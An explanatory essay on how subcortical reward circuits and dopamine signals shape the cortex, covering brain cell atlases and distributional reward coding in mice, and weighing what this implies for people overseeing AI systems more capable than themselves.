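# How subcortical reward signals steer the cortex, and what this shows about overseeing stronger AI

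## The argument and the brain parts it rests on

The cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, handles most perception, planning and speech. Much smaller structures beneath it, chiefly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, control breathing, hunger, sleep and body temperature. They also send out signals of reward and displeasure that change what the cortex and neighbouring regions learn. These signals are at least part of the reason people grow up liking food, warmth and company.

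Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend, see a hopeful precedent in the brain. Alignment looks hardest when the system is more capable than the people overseeing it, because they may be unable to judge its work. As these writers see it, a small, crude system in the brain has guided a large, clever one since the first vertebrates, about half a billion years ago. Whether that description is fair depends first on anatomy.

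### The parts and their sizes

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, 16 billion of them in the cortex, but both numbers are uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the total to a study of four men's brains, compared it with a study of five women's brains that found a much lower average, and concluded that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion. For the cortex alone, Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists four studies with averages between 10.2 and 21 billion. Most of the neurons outside the cortex are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head best known for helping to coordinate movement.

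The striatum, which lies under the cortex, is a group of nuclei (clusters of nerve cells) that receives signals from across the cortex and takes part in choosing actions and forming habits. In *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions*, Wegiel, Flory and colleagues (2014) counted between 49 and 65 million neurons in each of its two largest parts, the caudate nucleus and the putamen. These counts apparently cover only one side of the brain.

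The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, takes up 0.3% of adult brain volume, according to *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas*. It receives input from the spinal cord, the brainstem and the cortex, and it acts on the body through nerves and the hormones of the pituitary gland. The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord, and its uppermost part is the midbrain.

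Two neighbouring groups of cells in the midbrain release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons respond and how their connections change. *Molecular determinants of selective dopaminergic vulnerability in Parkinson's disease* (Brichta and Greengard, 2014) puts the human totals at 200,000 to 420,000 dopamine neurons in the larger group, the substantia nigra, and 60,000 to 65,000 in the ventral tegmental area beside it. On these counts, the cortex has between 20,000 and 80,000 neurons for every dopamine neuron.

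Relatively few dopamine neurons can reach a very large number of other cells because each one branches extensively. *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed* estimates that in rats, a single dopamine neuron of the substantia nigra makes between about 102,000 and 245,000 connections in the striatum. The branches also overlap. *Emerging regenerative medicine and tissue engineering strategies for Parkinson’s disease* reports that in rodents, one such neuron reaches about 75,000 striatal neurons, and each striatal neuron lies within reach of 95 to 194 dopamine neurons. By the figures in *Habitual behavior and dopamine cell vulnerability in Parkinson disease*, humans have about 32 times as many of these dopamine neurons as rats but a striatum about 300 times larger, so each human neuron must cover roughly ten times as much territory. This wiring is better suited to broadcasting a signal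 to many cells than to sending each cell a separate one, but it doesn't show what the neurons send.

Signals run in both directions between the large structures and the small ones. The two also receive sensory information separately. Information from the eyes, for example, goes to both the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that can turn the gaze toward a sudden movement. The cortex sends signals to the striatum, which influences the cortex in turn through other nuclei and the thalamus, a relay in the middle of the brain. The dopamine neurons receive signals from the hypothalamus, the rest of the brainstem, the cortex and the striatum. Most midbrain dopamine goes to the striatum, so dopamine's influence on the cortex is partly indirect.

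### Reward prediction error

The standard account of what dopamine neurons send comes from computer science. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so as to collect more reward over time. For each situation, or state, the program keeps an estimate of how much reward is still to come. That estimate is the value of the state. The program learns whenever events turn out better or worse than its estimates implied, and the size of the surprise is the reward prediction error:

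*error = reward now + γ × value of the next state − value of the present state*

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The program raises the value of the state it has just left if the error is positive and lowers that value if the error is negative.

In a simple example, a monkey sees a light, waits a second, and gets a drop of juice. The juice is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and every value starts at zero. The monkey corrects each value by the whole error at once, though real learners correct by a fraction of it over many more trials. The light comes at unpredictable times, so the moment before it keeps a value of zero.

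| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, no juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial the juice is a surprise, and the error of 1 raises the value of the pause to 1. On the second trial the error comes earlier, when the monkey passes from the light, which has no value yet, to the pause, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. By the third trial the error comes when the light appears, which is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the juice produces no error because the monkey fully expects it. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is −1 when the juice should have come. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded roughly this pattern from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired at unexpected juice, later fired at the cue instead,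 and briefly stopped firing when expected juice failed to arrive.

In this textbook form, the error is a scalar signal, meaning that it carries one number at a time, the same for every receiver. The animal can learn from that number that something went well, but it has to work out which of its recent thoughts or movements deserves the credit. Only the reward term in the formula has to come from the innate reward function, the genetically built rule by which the brain treats some situations as good or bad. The two values are the animal's own learned estimates, so they partly determine the signal that trains it.

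### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, has extended this picture to the whole brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of an online series he last revised in January 2026, he proposes that the brain has two subsystems. The learning subsystem consists of the cortex, striatum, cerebellum, hippocampus (essential to memory) and much of the amygdala (involved in fear and other emotions). The steering subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, including the midbrain dopamine neurons, and issues rewards and other control signals.

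Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a structure "learns from scratch". A structure does so if its outputs at the start of life help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only as it learns. An artificial neural network with random initial settings starts the same way. The genes still supply a great deal, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring plan and the speed at which different areas learn, so the cortex is not a blank slate on this account. Byrnes estimates that the cortex and striatum together make up about 80% of brain volume and the cerebellum about 10%. Adding some smaller areas, he claims that more than 90% of the brain learns from scratch.

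The steering subsystem, by contrast, works from birth. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a bird of prey, and connects directly to another brainstem circuit for running away. Byrnes argues that evolution could not have built this reflex on the visual cortex, because the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent birds. The steering subsystem therefore needs its own access to the senses. Differences in innate rewards also explain how similar learning machinery can produce such different animals. Squirrels have innate rewards for burying nuts, while humans have them for, among other things, the good opinion of other people.

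In that last example, it is unclear how the hypothalamus could reward anything to do with a colleague or a reputation, since it has no concept of either. Adam Marblestone, in an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, gives the similar example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. The shame comes partly from innate circuits, but "admired scientist" is a pattern that the individual's cortex learned.

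Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he places mostly in the striatum and nearby areas. Each one receives input from many learned neurons and predicts one particular reaction of the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps, crying or reward. Connections that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the others weaken. After enough experience, the cortical pattern for "admired scientist" can trigger such a prediction. The steering subsystem can act on the prediction because it is expressed in terms of the subsystem's own reactions. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

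The boundary between the subsystems is contested, and Byrnes has moved it. In July 2024 he withdrew the claim that the pallidum, a set of nuclei next to the striatum, learns from scratch, and he now groups parts of it with the brainstem. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) adopts his two subsystems and assigns the pallidum to the steering subsystem.

The deeper disagreement is over the cortex. Byrnes expects disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised modules, and from researchers who think evolution "pretrained" the cortex with useful behaviour. He counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly on his side and, with reservations, the book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* by George Ellis and Mark Solms. He suspects that most neuroscientists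 have never considered the question in these terms.

Newborns are hard to use as a test of the hypothesis, which implies that any useful behaviour before learning comes from the steering subsystem. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out a tongue or stick out their own at anything interesting. Byrnes also points to the similar structure of cortical areas that do very different jobs, and to cells in the cerebellum and elsewhere whose fine connections seem to be random, so that the circuits downstream could use them only by learning. But he says his confidence comes mostly from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that it kept leading to explanations that made sense. That is a good reason for him to keep using the hypothesis, but a weaker one for anyone else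 to believe it. Whether it is true matters for AI because, if evolution built some wants directly into the cortex, the steering signals did not produce them.

### The argument in four premises

With these parts in place, the hopeful argument can take a definite form.

1. The steering subsystem is small and simple compared with the cortex.
2. The signal it sends is narrow, amounting to a few numbers and perhaps only one.
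3. That signal shapes the cortex reliably, so that nearly everyone ends up with much the same basic wants.
4. The relation between the two resembles the relation between people and an AI more capable than they are.

If all four hold, the brain is an actual case of a weak overseer keeping a strong learner on course through a low-bandwidth channel, and the case carries over to AI. One case is enough to show that such oversight is possible in principle, but not to estimate how likely it is to succeed or to work out what an engineer should build.

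The argument needs each premise for a different reason. If the steering subsystem were intricate, it would be a poor stand-in for a crude overseer, even if it had few cells. If its signal were rich, people might have to give an AI far more feedback than the argument suggests. If it didn't steer the cortex reliably, the brain would not be an example of successful oversight. And if the brain didn't resemble AI in the relevant ways, the neuroscience would have no bearing on AI oversight. This last premise is also the one that AI researchers can approach by studying AI systems, as OpenAI has done in experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one.

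The argument's proponents look to the brain for different things. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, argued in 2022 that alignment research should treat people as evidence. They complained that the field kept inventing abstract problems, such as how to write a program that would fill the universe with diamonds, and then proposing solutions, with little reason to think that either would lead to progress. Some people already care about diamonds, so some process in their brains and lives must have produced that concern, even if no one has explained it yet.

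Turner and Pope imagined an alien who mentions in passing that its people dealt with alignment long ago by training "protein computers" on fairly crude rewards, and who leaves a few billion of them behind. Researchers would stop their other work to study these machines, which stand for humans.

This is a case for a research programme, not a forecast. Its proponents explicitly declined to reason from "it works for people" to "it will work for something slightly smarter", and they allowed that human values might prove too messy to understand. Readers objected that people often treat weaker creatures badly, and that human decency may depend on a rough equality of power. The reply was that some people do care deeply about animals, and that nobody can say how far such care would extend until somebody knows the mechanism.

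The best phrase for the argument comes from Beren Millidge, who works across neuroscience and machine learning. He wrote in 2023 that human values are an "existence proof" (an example showing that something is possible) that intelligent agents can reach some level of alignment with some moral code. This claim is modest because it specifies neither the level nor the code. Millidge also thinks that people absorb their values mainly through language and culture, that the cortex stores them as webs of association, and that they are only loosely tied to innate drives. If so, the existence proof still holds, but the steering subsystem deserves less credit, because other people did much of the steering, and they were about as clever as the person they steered.

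Byrnes takes the opposite view of where motives come from. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he traces every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the innate reward function. One of his reasons is that learning algorithms do not produce motives from nothing. For example, MuZero, a program that learned to master board games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. This supports a strong causal role for the steering subsystem, but it does not show that the results are reliable, since an animal's desires can require a reward and still depend a good deal on chance and upbringing.

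Pope returned to the subject in 2023 with Nora Belrose, and they used the brain's reward circuits as part of an openly optimistic case that people will be able to control AI. Marblestone is more guarded. He expects some of the most useful ideas in alignment to come from studying how the steering subsystem trains the learner, but says that if large language models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, people may learn little about AI safety from Byrnes's model.

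Byrnes, whose framework makes it possible to state the argument, is not much reassured by it. He expects future engineers to build AI on the brain's general plan, with a place in the code for a reward function. He thinks the wrong reward function would produce a machine callously indifferent to human welfare, and he writes that no one knows what the right one would be.

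## Brain cell atlases: how complex the steering system is

The first premise of the hopeful argument is that the steering subsystem is small and simple compared with the cortex. Neuron counts help measure its size, but a small structure can have more kinds of parts than a large one. The number of neuron types in each region is a better guide to complexity, and since 2023 neuroscientists have had such counts for whole brains.

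### How an atlas sorts cells

Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same genes, but each cell uses only some of them. A cell copies its active genes into RNA, so its RNA shows which genes it is using. To build an atlas, researchers cut a brain into pieces, separate the cells or their nuclei, and read the RNA in each one. This gives each cell a list of numbers, one per gene. Software then groups cells with similar lists into clusters, and each cluster is a candidate cell type.

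Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, took tissue from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice and obtained usable readings from about 4.4 million nuclei. Their software divided the nuclei into smaller and smaller groups until it could no longer find at least three marker genes to distinguish the parts of a group. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. To locate the clusters, the team laid slices of another mouse brain on arrays of tiny beads that capture the RNA at each spot.

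A second team, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), also covered the whole mouse brain in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, but worked mainly from whole cells. They sorted about 4 million cells into 5,322 clusters and grouped these into 338 broader subclasses. The pattern in the table below is clear, although their main groupings of neurons cross regional borders in places and some inhibitory types belong to both the second and third rows.

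| Neurons in the mouse brain | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the same areas, the striatum and the pallidum, with some from the hypothalamus | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus, with parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and a small neighbouring area | 10 | 148 |
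| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The cortex and the areas grouped with it have 4 to 15 times the volume of other major structures, and the team profiled far more cells there than anywhere else, but the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain each produced more clusters. Langlieb and colleagues instead counted the cell types needed to account for 95% of the mapped spots in each small structure. The midbrain had the highest count, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, the two lower parts of the brainstem.

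The human brain shows a similar pattern. The Allen Institute's *Whole Human Brain Taxonomy* describes an atlas of more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in three donors' brains, grouped into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Axios reported in *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) that the brainstem and hypothalamus had many more types of neuron than the cortex. Kimberly Siletti, one of the researchers, told Axios that the team was a little surprised and that the result "probably reflects how complex the brain stem is". The cerebellum, which has most of the brain's neurons, was the least complex region.

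About a third of the human subclusters belong to one mixed group that the researchers called "splatter" neurons because they scatter across a plot. These neurons are most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* describes a matching group in a separate set of tissue, so they do not seem to be an artefact of one laboratory's methods.

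### From cell types to a reward function

In February 2026, Chen and Macosko, the senior researchers on the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues, built a general theory on these counts. They start from the observation that neighbouring parts of the cortex, striatum or cerebellum contain largely the same cell types in slightly different proportions, whereas most of the small nuclei in the hypothalamus and brainstem have their own cell types.

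Chen and Macosko explain this by what each subsystem has to do. The cortex can use the same parts for a new job because what an area represents depends mostly on the input it receives, so areas that handle vision and language look much alike. Evolution can enlarge such a structure by making more copies of a module, much as engineers improve an AI model by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In their view, this is how the human cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only six million years.

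An inborn behaviour needs its own circuitry. To produce a swallow, a circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order, track breathing so that food stays out of the airway, and respond to what is in the mouth and stomach. The animal has no time to learn this by trial and error, so the genes must supply the circuit, which is of little use for anything else. Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to "business logic", the part of a company's software that deals with tax rules and other special cases, which programmers have to write out one by one.

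The last step extends this reasoning from behaviour to motivation. People have innate aversions to many things, including pain, thirst, itch, nausea, loneliness and embarrassment. In rodents, researchers can produce thirst, itch, nausea or the hunger for air by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko conclude that the innate reward function is "high-dimensional", meaning that it depends on many separate variables. They contrast it with the reward for AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whereas an animal can fail in many more ways and can't start again.

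They summarise the difference between the subsystems as two power laws, each of the form

*number of cell types = c × (number of neurons)^b*

If the exponent *b* is below 1, the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and if it is above 1, it grows faster. For example, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if the exponent were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if it were 1.2. Chen and Macosko place the learning regions below 1 and the steering regions above 1, but they give no value for either exponent in their text.

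The measurements are only counts of the neurons and cell types in each region of the mouse brain. Comparing regions in living mice doesn't reveal how any of them evolved. Yao and colleagues looked at much the same pattern and suggested nearly the opposite history. They proposed that the deep regions are ancient and tightly constrained, so their cell types have changed little, while the types in the upper regions have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko can point to evidence of new cell types in the midbrain in recent evolutionary time, but settling the matter would take atlases of many species.

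The inference from cell types to rewards is even weaker. The review's most detailed example is swallowing, a motor programme that, as described, doesn't involve shaping the cortex's goals. The brainstem also controls breathing, heart rate and posture. An unknown fraction of its cell types contributes to the reward function, so we can infer little from the total number about how many dimensions that function has.

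The review credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thanks him for help with the writing, so it also isn't independent support for his division of the brain. The counts are better evidence, because they came first and two teams obtained similar rankings.

### Problems with counting types

The total number of cell types depends heavily on the method. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the whole mouse brain with only 308 clusters. *A single-cell multi-omic atlas spanning the adult rhesus macaque brain* gives 112 or 397 clusters for the same monkey data, depending on how finely the researchers divided the cells. Even the two large mouse atlases give different counts for particular kinds of cell. Langlieb and colleagues counted 13 kinds of dopamine neuron in the whole brain, and Yao and colleagues counted 39 in the midbrain alone.

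This would matter most if a coarser method changed the ranking of regions, and it might. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain resemble one another more than clusters in the cortex do, so a stricter standard might merge many of the subcortical ones. Their subclasses, which are coarser groups than clusters, allow a rough check. The two midbrain and hindbrain rows of the table together have 4.8 times as many clusters as the row for excitatory cortical neurons, and the gap narrows only a little, to 4.2 times, when subclasses are counted instead.

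Some clusters may reflect a neuron's location more than its function. Dan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial patterning of transcriptional and regulatory programs in the primate subcortex*, mapped the deeper brain regions of marmoset monkeys. Neurons in the same place shared features of DNA packaging beyond what their common ancestry would explain. The team also trained a program to assign cells to clusters, and it was right more than half the time for only about 57% of the clusters. Most of its errors were between similar clusters. Yao and colleagues reached a median accuracy of 87% on a comparable test, but they too warn that some clusters may not be true cell types.

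Other errors lower the count of cell types. Separating the cells for analysis easily damages large neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, so the mouse atlas probably omits some types in the regions where it already lists the most.

A count of cell types is only a rough measure of how much specialised design a region has at birth. Relatively few genes can mark out a great many types by working in combination. Langlieb and colleagues needed a median of three genes to distinguish a type from all the others, and 500 genes taken three at a time give more than 20 million combinations. The count also leaves out the connections between neurons, where most of what an animal learns is thought to be stored, so it would be much the same for a cortex that had learned a great deal as for one that had learned very little.

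### How long a description it would take

Complexity can also mean the length of the shortest full description of a thing. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes guesses that describing the innate drives that matter most for AI safety, those behind compassion and similar motives, would take "probably hundreds of lines of pseudocode". Pseudocode is an informal outline of a program, written for people to read.

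A few of those lines might specify when to laugh, for example. Byrnes believes that a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger, such as a playmate's paw, but has no other reason to think it is in trouble. Marblestone notes in *Asterisk* that researchers have found circuits of this sort in tickled rats. The rule is short, but the brain needs a set of detectors, built from neurons, to recognize "mild signs of danger", so a few hundred lines could easily depend on hundreds of cell types.

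The guess is therefore compatible with the atlases, though it leaves out hunger, swallowing and most of the steering subsystem's other functions. But Byrnes doesn't derive the figure from anything, and he says nobody knows what the lines are. Pope and Belrose had emphasized the relative simplicity of human drives. Byrnes agreed that the drives are simple compared with a large trained AI model, but he didn't see why this should reassure anyone who doesn't know what the drives are.

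The genome puts a firmer limit on how much of the brain can be innate. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

*3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 775 megabytes*

That is the most information the DNA sequence can carry, and it has to describe the whole body, including the liver and the immune system. The part that describes the steering subsystem must be smaller, though nobody can say by how much. This limit doesn't count whatever the egg cell and the womb contribute, but those contributions are unlikely to include a detailed plan of the brain.

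The cortex has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each stored one bit, the total would be about 12.5 terabytes, or 16,000 times the capacity of the genome. The genes therefore can't specify cortical connections one at a time, but they can supply rules for growing and adjusting them. The rest has to come from experience and chance.

This supports the view that learning fills in most of the detail of the cortex, but it doesn't establish Byrnes's proposal that the cortex starts out useless. A compact rule can produce a lot of useful structure, and the genome's 775 megabytes leave room for many such rules in either subsystem, as well as for a very elaborate reward function. At 50 characters a line, 500 lines of pseudocode would take 25 kilobytes, about one part in 31,000 of that capacity.

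### Small, simple and unintelligent

The hopeful argument tends to treat the steering subsystem's being small, simple and unintelligent as a single property, but systems often have one of these properties without the others. A system is small if it has few neurons or takes up little space, simple if a short description covers it, and unintelligent if it can't learn much, form new concepts or make plans. The cerebellum, for example, is large but relatively simple, because it has an enormous number of neurons but few types. A tax code can be complex enough to fill thousands of pages, yet it has no intelligence.

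The steering subsystem is certainly small, but the premise that it is simpler than the cortex is probably false if it refers to how evolution built the two. The steering subsystem has more specialised parts, so its innate design appears to be more intricate. The premise is reasonable if it refers to what the cortex has learned. An adult's cortex is much more complex than the steering subsystem, because its connections can hold thousands of times more information than the genes could have supplied.

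The case for calling the steering subsystem unintelligent is stronger. Marblestone describes it as a bundle of mostly fixed instincts with very little capacity to learn or handle concepts. Its separate senses, such as the innate visual system in the superior colliculus, respond to cues that mattered to an animal's ancestors. The subsystem does change over a lifetime. Puberty, for example, alters the strength of different drives. Chen and Macosko regard such changes as planned responses, more like updating a variable in a program than learning.

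The first premise is therefore safer if limited to the claim that an unintelligent system steers an intelligent one. That would still be an interesting precedent for people who expect to oversee AI cleverer than themselves, but it would no longer suggest that crude oversight is enough. An unintelligent system can work well if its rules are detailed and evolution has tested them over a very long time.

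This reading fits the lesson Chen and Macosko draw for AI better than the hopeful one does. They suggest that alignment may be hard partly because AI systems lack a reward function as rich as the brain's. Developers of language models typically train a large network first and then adjust it with a reward model, a program that estimates which answers people would prefer. The brain's learner instead develops under many innate drives that check and balance one another. If Chen and Macosko are right, a developer who wanted to copy the brain's method would have to supply much more than a few simple rewards.

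## Dopamine recordings in mice: a range of reward predictions instead of one

In the textbook account, every dopamine neuron sends roughly the same number, the reward prediction error. Older recordings seemed to fit this account. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, reports that the neurons responded equally to cues for a likely small reward and an unlikely large one if the two rewards had the same average value. The textbook account is the main support for the hopeful argument's second premise, that the steering subsystem guides the cortex with a few numbers, perhaps only one.

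Closer study of individual neurons has since weakened the idea that dopamine carries a single reward prediction. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, argued that dopamine neurons send a vector signal, with several numbers sent at once on separate channels that together describe the whole range of rewards an animal might get. The team, from Google's AI company DeepMind, University College London and Harvard, took the idea from machine learning and tested it on recordings that a Harvard laboratory had already made in mice.

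### Learning the spread as well as the average

An ordinary reinforcement learning program predicts the average reward that follows each situation, so it can't distinguish a safe reward from a gamble with the same average. A distributional reinforcement learning program learns the whole spread of possible rewards by keeping many predictions at once, some close to the best outcomes and some close to the worst.

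This takes only one change to the textbook rule. Normally the program multiplies every error by the same learning rate, a number that sets how far the prediction moves. In the distributional version, each prediction V has its own error signal and two learning rates, a⁺ for errors above zero and a⁻ for errors below zero:

*if the error is positive: new V = old V + a⁺ × error*

*if the error is negative: new V = old V + a⁻ × error*

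A prediction and its error signal make up one channel. The balance between the two rates determines where the prediction settles:

*τ = a⁺ / (a⁺ + a⁻)*

When τ (tau) is above 0.5, a good surprise moves the prediction further than a bad one of the same size. The prediction climbs until good surprises are small or rare enough for the bad ones to cancel them. When τ is below 0.5, the prediction settles below the average, and when τ is exactly 0.5, it settles on the average. Researchers call channels with a high τ optimistic and those with a low τ pessimistic. Even the most optimistic channel never predicts more than the best available outcome.

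The resting place is called an expectile. An expectile is a summary of a distribution that generalises the mean by weighting surprises above and below it unequally. Suppose that a reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. Half the time the reward exceeds V by 10 − V, and half the time it falls short by V. The pushes cancel when

*τ × ½ × (10 − V) = (1 − τ) × ½ × V*

which simplifies to V = 10 × τ. The table gives the result for three channels, along with their errors on later trials. It includes a trial on which the experimenter unexpectedly gives a reward of 5.

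| τ | Prediction for the gamble | Error if 0 arrives | Error if 5 arrives | Error if 10 arrives | Prediction if the reward is always 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | −2 | +3 | +8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | −8 | −3 | +2 | 5 |

The reward of 5 is more than the first channel predicts, equal to what the second predicts and less than what the third predicts, so the three errors differ. This could not happen if all dopamine neurons sent the same error. As the last column shows, a learner needs the whole set of channels to tell the gamble from a certain reward of 5. Both have the same average, and the middle channel predicts 5 for both, but the full set predicts 2, 5 and 8 for the gamble and 5, 5 and 5 for the certain reward.

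If the channels responded only to the direction of each surprise, not its size, they would settle at quantiles instead. For example, a channel with a⁺ three times as large as a⁻ would settle at the level that three quarters of rewards fall below. Dabney and colleagues used expectiles because dopamine responses grew roughly in proportion to the size of the surprise.

Engineers adopted the method because it can double or more than double the performance of a deep learning system. On a standard set of 57 Atari video games, it helped more than other well-known improvements. The game-playing program still chose its actions by the average of its predictions, so the benefit came from what it had learned.

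A small simulation suggests how a richer error signal can teach a program something it can use later. Each program saw a picture of a dog or a bird and then received a reward. Birds always brought +1, while dogs brought −1 or +3 with equal chance. A program that learned only average rewards didn't learn to distinguish dogs from birds, because both averaged +1. The distributional program did, because the two animals led to different spreads of reward, and it adjusted much faster when dogs began to bring +3 every time. Most of this advantage disappeared if the researchers replaced the animals with aeroplanes and ships at the moment of the change, so it probably came mostly from having already learned to tell dogs from birds.

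### Two tasks and 71 neurons

The recordings came from the ventral tegmental area, one of the two midbrain groups of dopamine neurons. The Harvard researchers had genetically altered the mice so that their dopamine neurons, and no others nearby, fired in response to blue light. This let them confirm that each neuron they recorded was a dopamine neuron.

In the first task, mice received drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, in random order. On some trials an odour signalled that water was coming, but not how much. The recordings from this task covered 40 neurons in five mice. In the second task, different mice learned to associate each of three odours with a different chance (10%, 50% or 90%) of receiving a drop of fixed size. These recordings covered 31 neurons, also in five mice.

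In the distributional model, the drop size at which a neuron switches from pausing to firing faster, called its reversal point, equals the channel's own prediction and should vary from neuron to neuron. If every neuron compared the drop with the same average, the reversal points would all be about the same. Dabney and colleagues found that the lowest reversal points lay between the two smallest drop sizes and the highest between the two largest. When a drop of 5 microlitres arrived, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Responses also differed within a single mouse. In the animal with the most recordings, 6 of 16 neurons increased their firing and 5 decreased it.

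To test whether the differences between neurons were random, the team repeatedly split the trials into two random halves and estimated each neuron's reversal point in both. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.58 (P = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the neurons did not really differ). The differences are therefore stable, but the measurement is rough, because one set of estimates accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other.

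The odour task gave a similar result. On the textbook account, each neuron's response to the 50% odour should fall at the same relative position between its responses to the 10% and 90% odours. But in 10 of the 31 neurons the response was shifted significantly towards the response to the 90% odour, and in 9 it was shifted significantly towards the response to the 10% odour (P = 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the differences across the whole group). Most neurons were recorded on different days, but changes in how hopeful a mouse was probably don't explain the differences. The shifts did not follow how eagerly the mice licked the spout, and four neurons recorded at the same moment also differed (P = 1.4 × 10⁻⁷).

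Nearby inhibitory neurons, which probably supply the predictions that dopamine neurons subtract from the reward, showed the same mixture. In one mouse, 12 of 36 were consistently optimistic and 11 consistently pessimistic.

Differences between neurons could have many causes, so the next prediction is a stronger test. If unequal learning rates make some neurons optimistic and others pessimistic, the optimistic ones should respond relatively strongly to good surprises and the pessimistic ones to bad surprises. For each neuron, the team fitted separate straight lines to the responses above and below its reversal point, then calculated τ from the two slopes. The values averaged 0.48 but varied reliably between neurons (P = 4 × 10⁻⁷). Neurons with a higher τ also had higher reversal points (P = 8.1 × 10⁻⁵), including within the mouse with the most recordings (P = 0.002). The team calculated τ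 from one half of the trials and the reversal point from the other, so that an error in one could not produce a matching error in the other.

Finally, the researchers tried to work backwards from the neurons to the rewards. They treated each reversal point as the expectile for that neuron's τ and used a computer to find the distribution of drop sizes that best fitted all the reversal points. This distribution had several peaks, in roughly the same places as those of the true distribution. A simulation of the textbook model did not produce this match, and distorting the measured values of τ spoiled it.

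The team made the search easier by restricting it to the range of rewards that the mice had actually received. Without that restriction the answers were similar but more variable. In the odour task the team could not measure τ and inferred it from each neuron's relative optimism, which makes the good match there less impressive. Even the better demonstration shows only that a scientist who knows every neuron's τ can recover the information, not that the rest of the brain uses it.

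### Other explanations for the differences

The laboratory that made the recordings had used them in 2016 to argue nearly the opposite, that all dopamine neurons follow one common response curve and differ only in scale. Both analyses are correct for the periods they cover. The earlier one covered the first 600 milliseconds after the water arrived, where the common curve explains 80% of the variance in responses. Dabney and colleagues left out the first 200 milliseconds because the neurons initially react to the click of the feeder, regardless of the drop's size. In the remaining period, the common curve explains only 40% of the variance.

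There is a good reason to leave out the click, but doing so means the evidence comes from the later, smaller part of the response. Allowing each neuron its own balance of good and bad surprises reduced the error in predicting unseen trials by only 3.4%. The team's simulations suggest that such a small difference in firing can greatly affect the reward distribution the neurons represent. Still, the effect is subtle, which helps explain why earlier researchers, who usually averaged over neurons, treated the variation as noise. One early paper on reward probability mentioned it only in a footnote.

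The team also simulated several ways in which neurons that share a single prediction might appear to have different ones.

| What might differ between neurons with a shared prediction | What the simulation or analysis showed |
|---|---|
| Random noise in each response | No stable differences in reversal point |
| A constant added to each neuron's firing at all times | No differences, because the analysis subtracts the resting rate |
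| A constant added only when a reward arrives | Stable differences, but no link between τ and the reversal point |
| A constant added at all times, with firing that levels off at its limits | Apparent differences, but neurons with a higher τ have lower reversal points |
| The slopes for good and bad surprises, with noise and firing that levels off | Apparent differences, but no positive link between τ and the reversal point |

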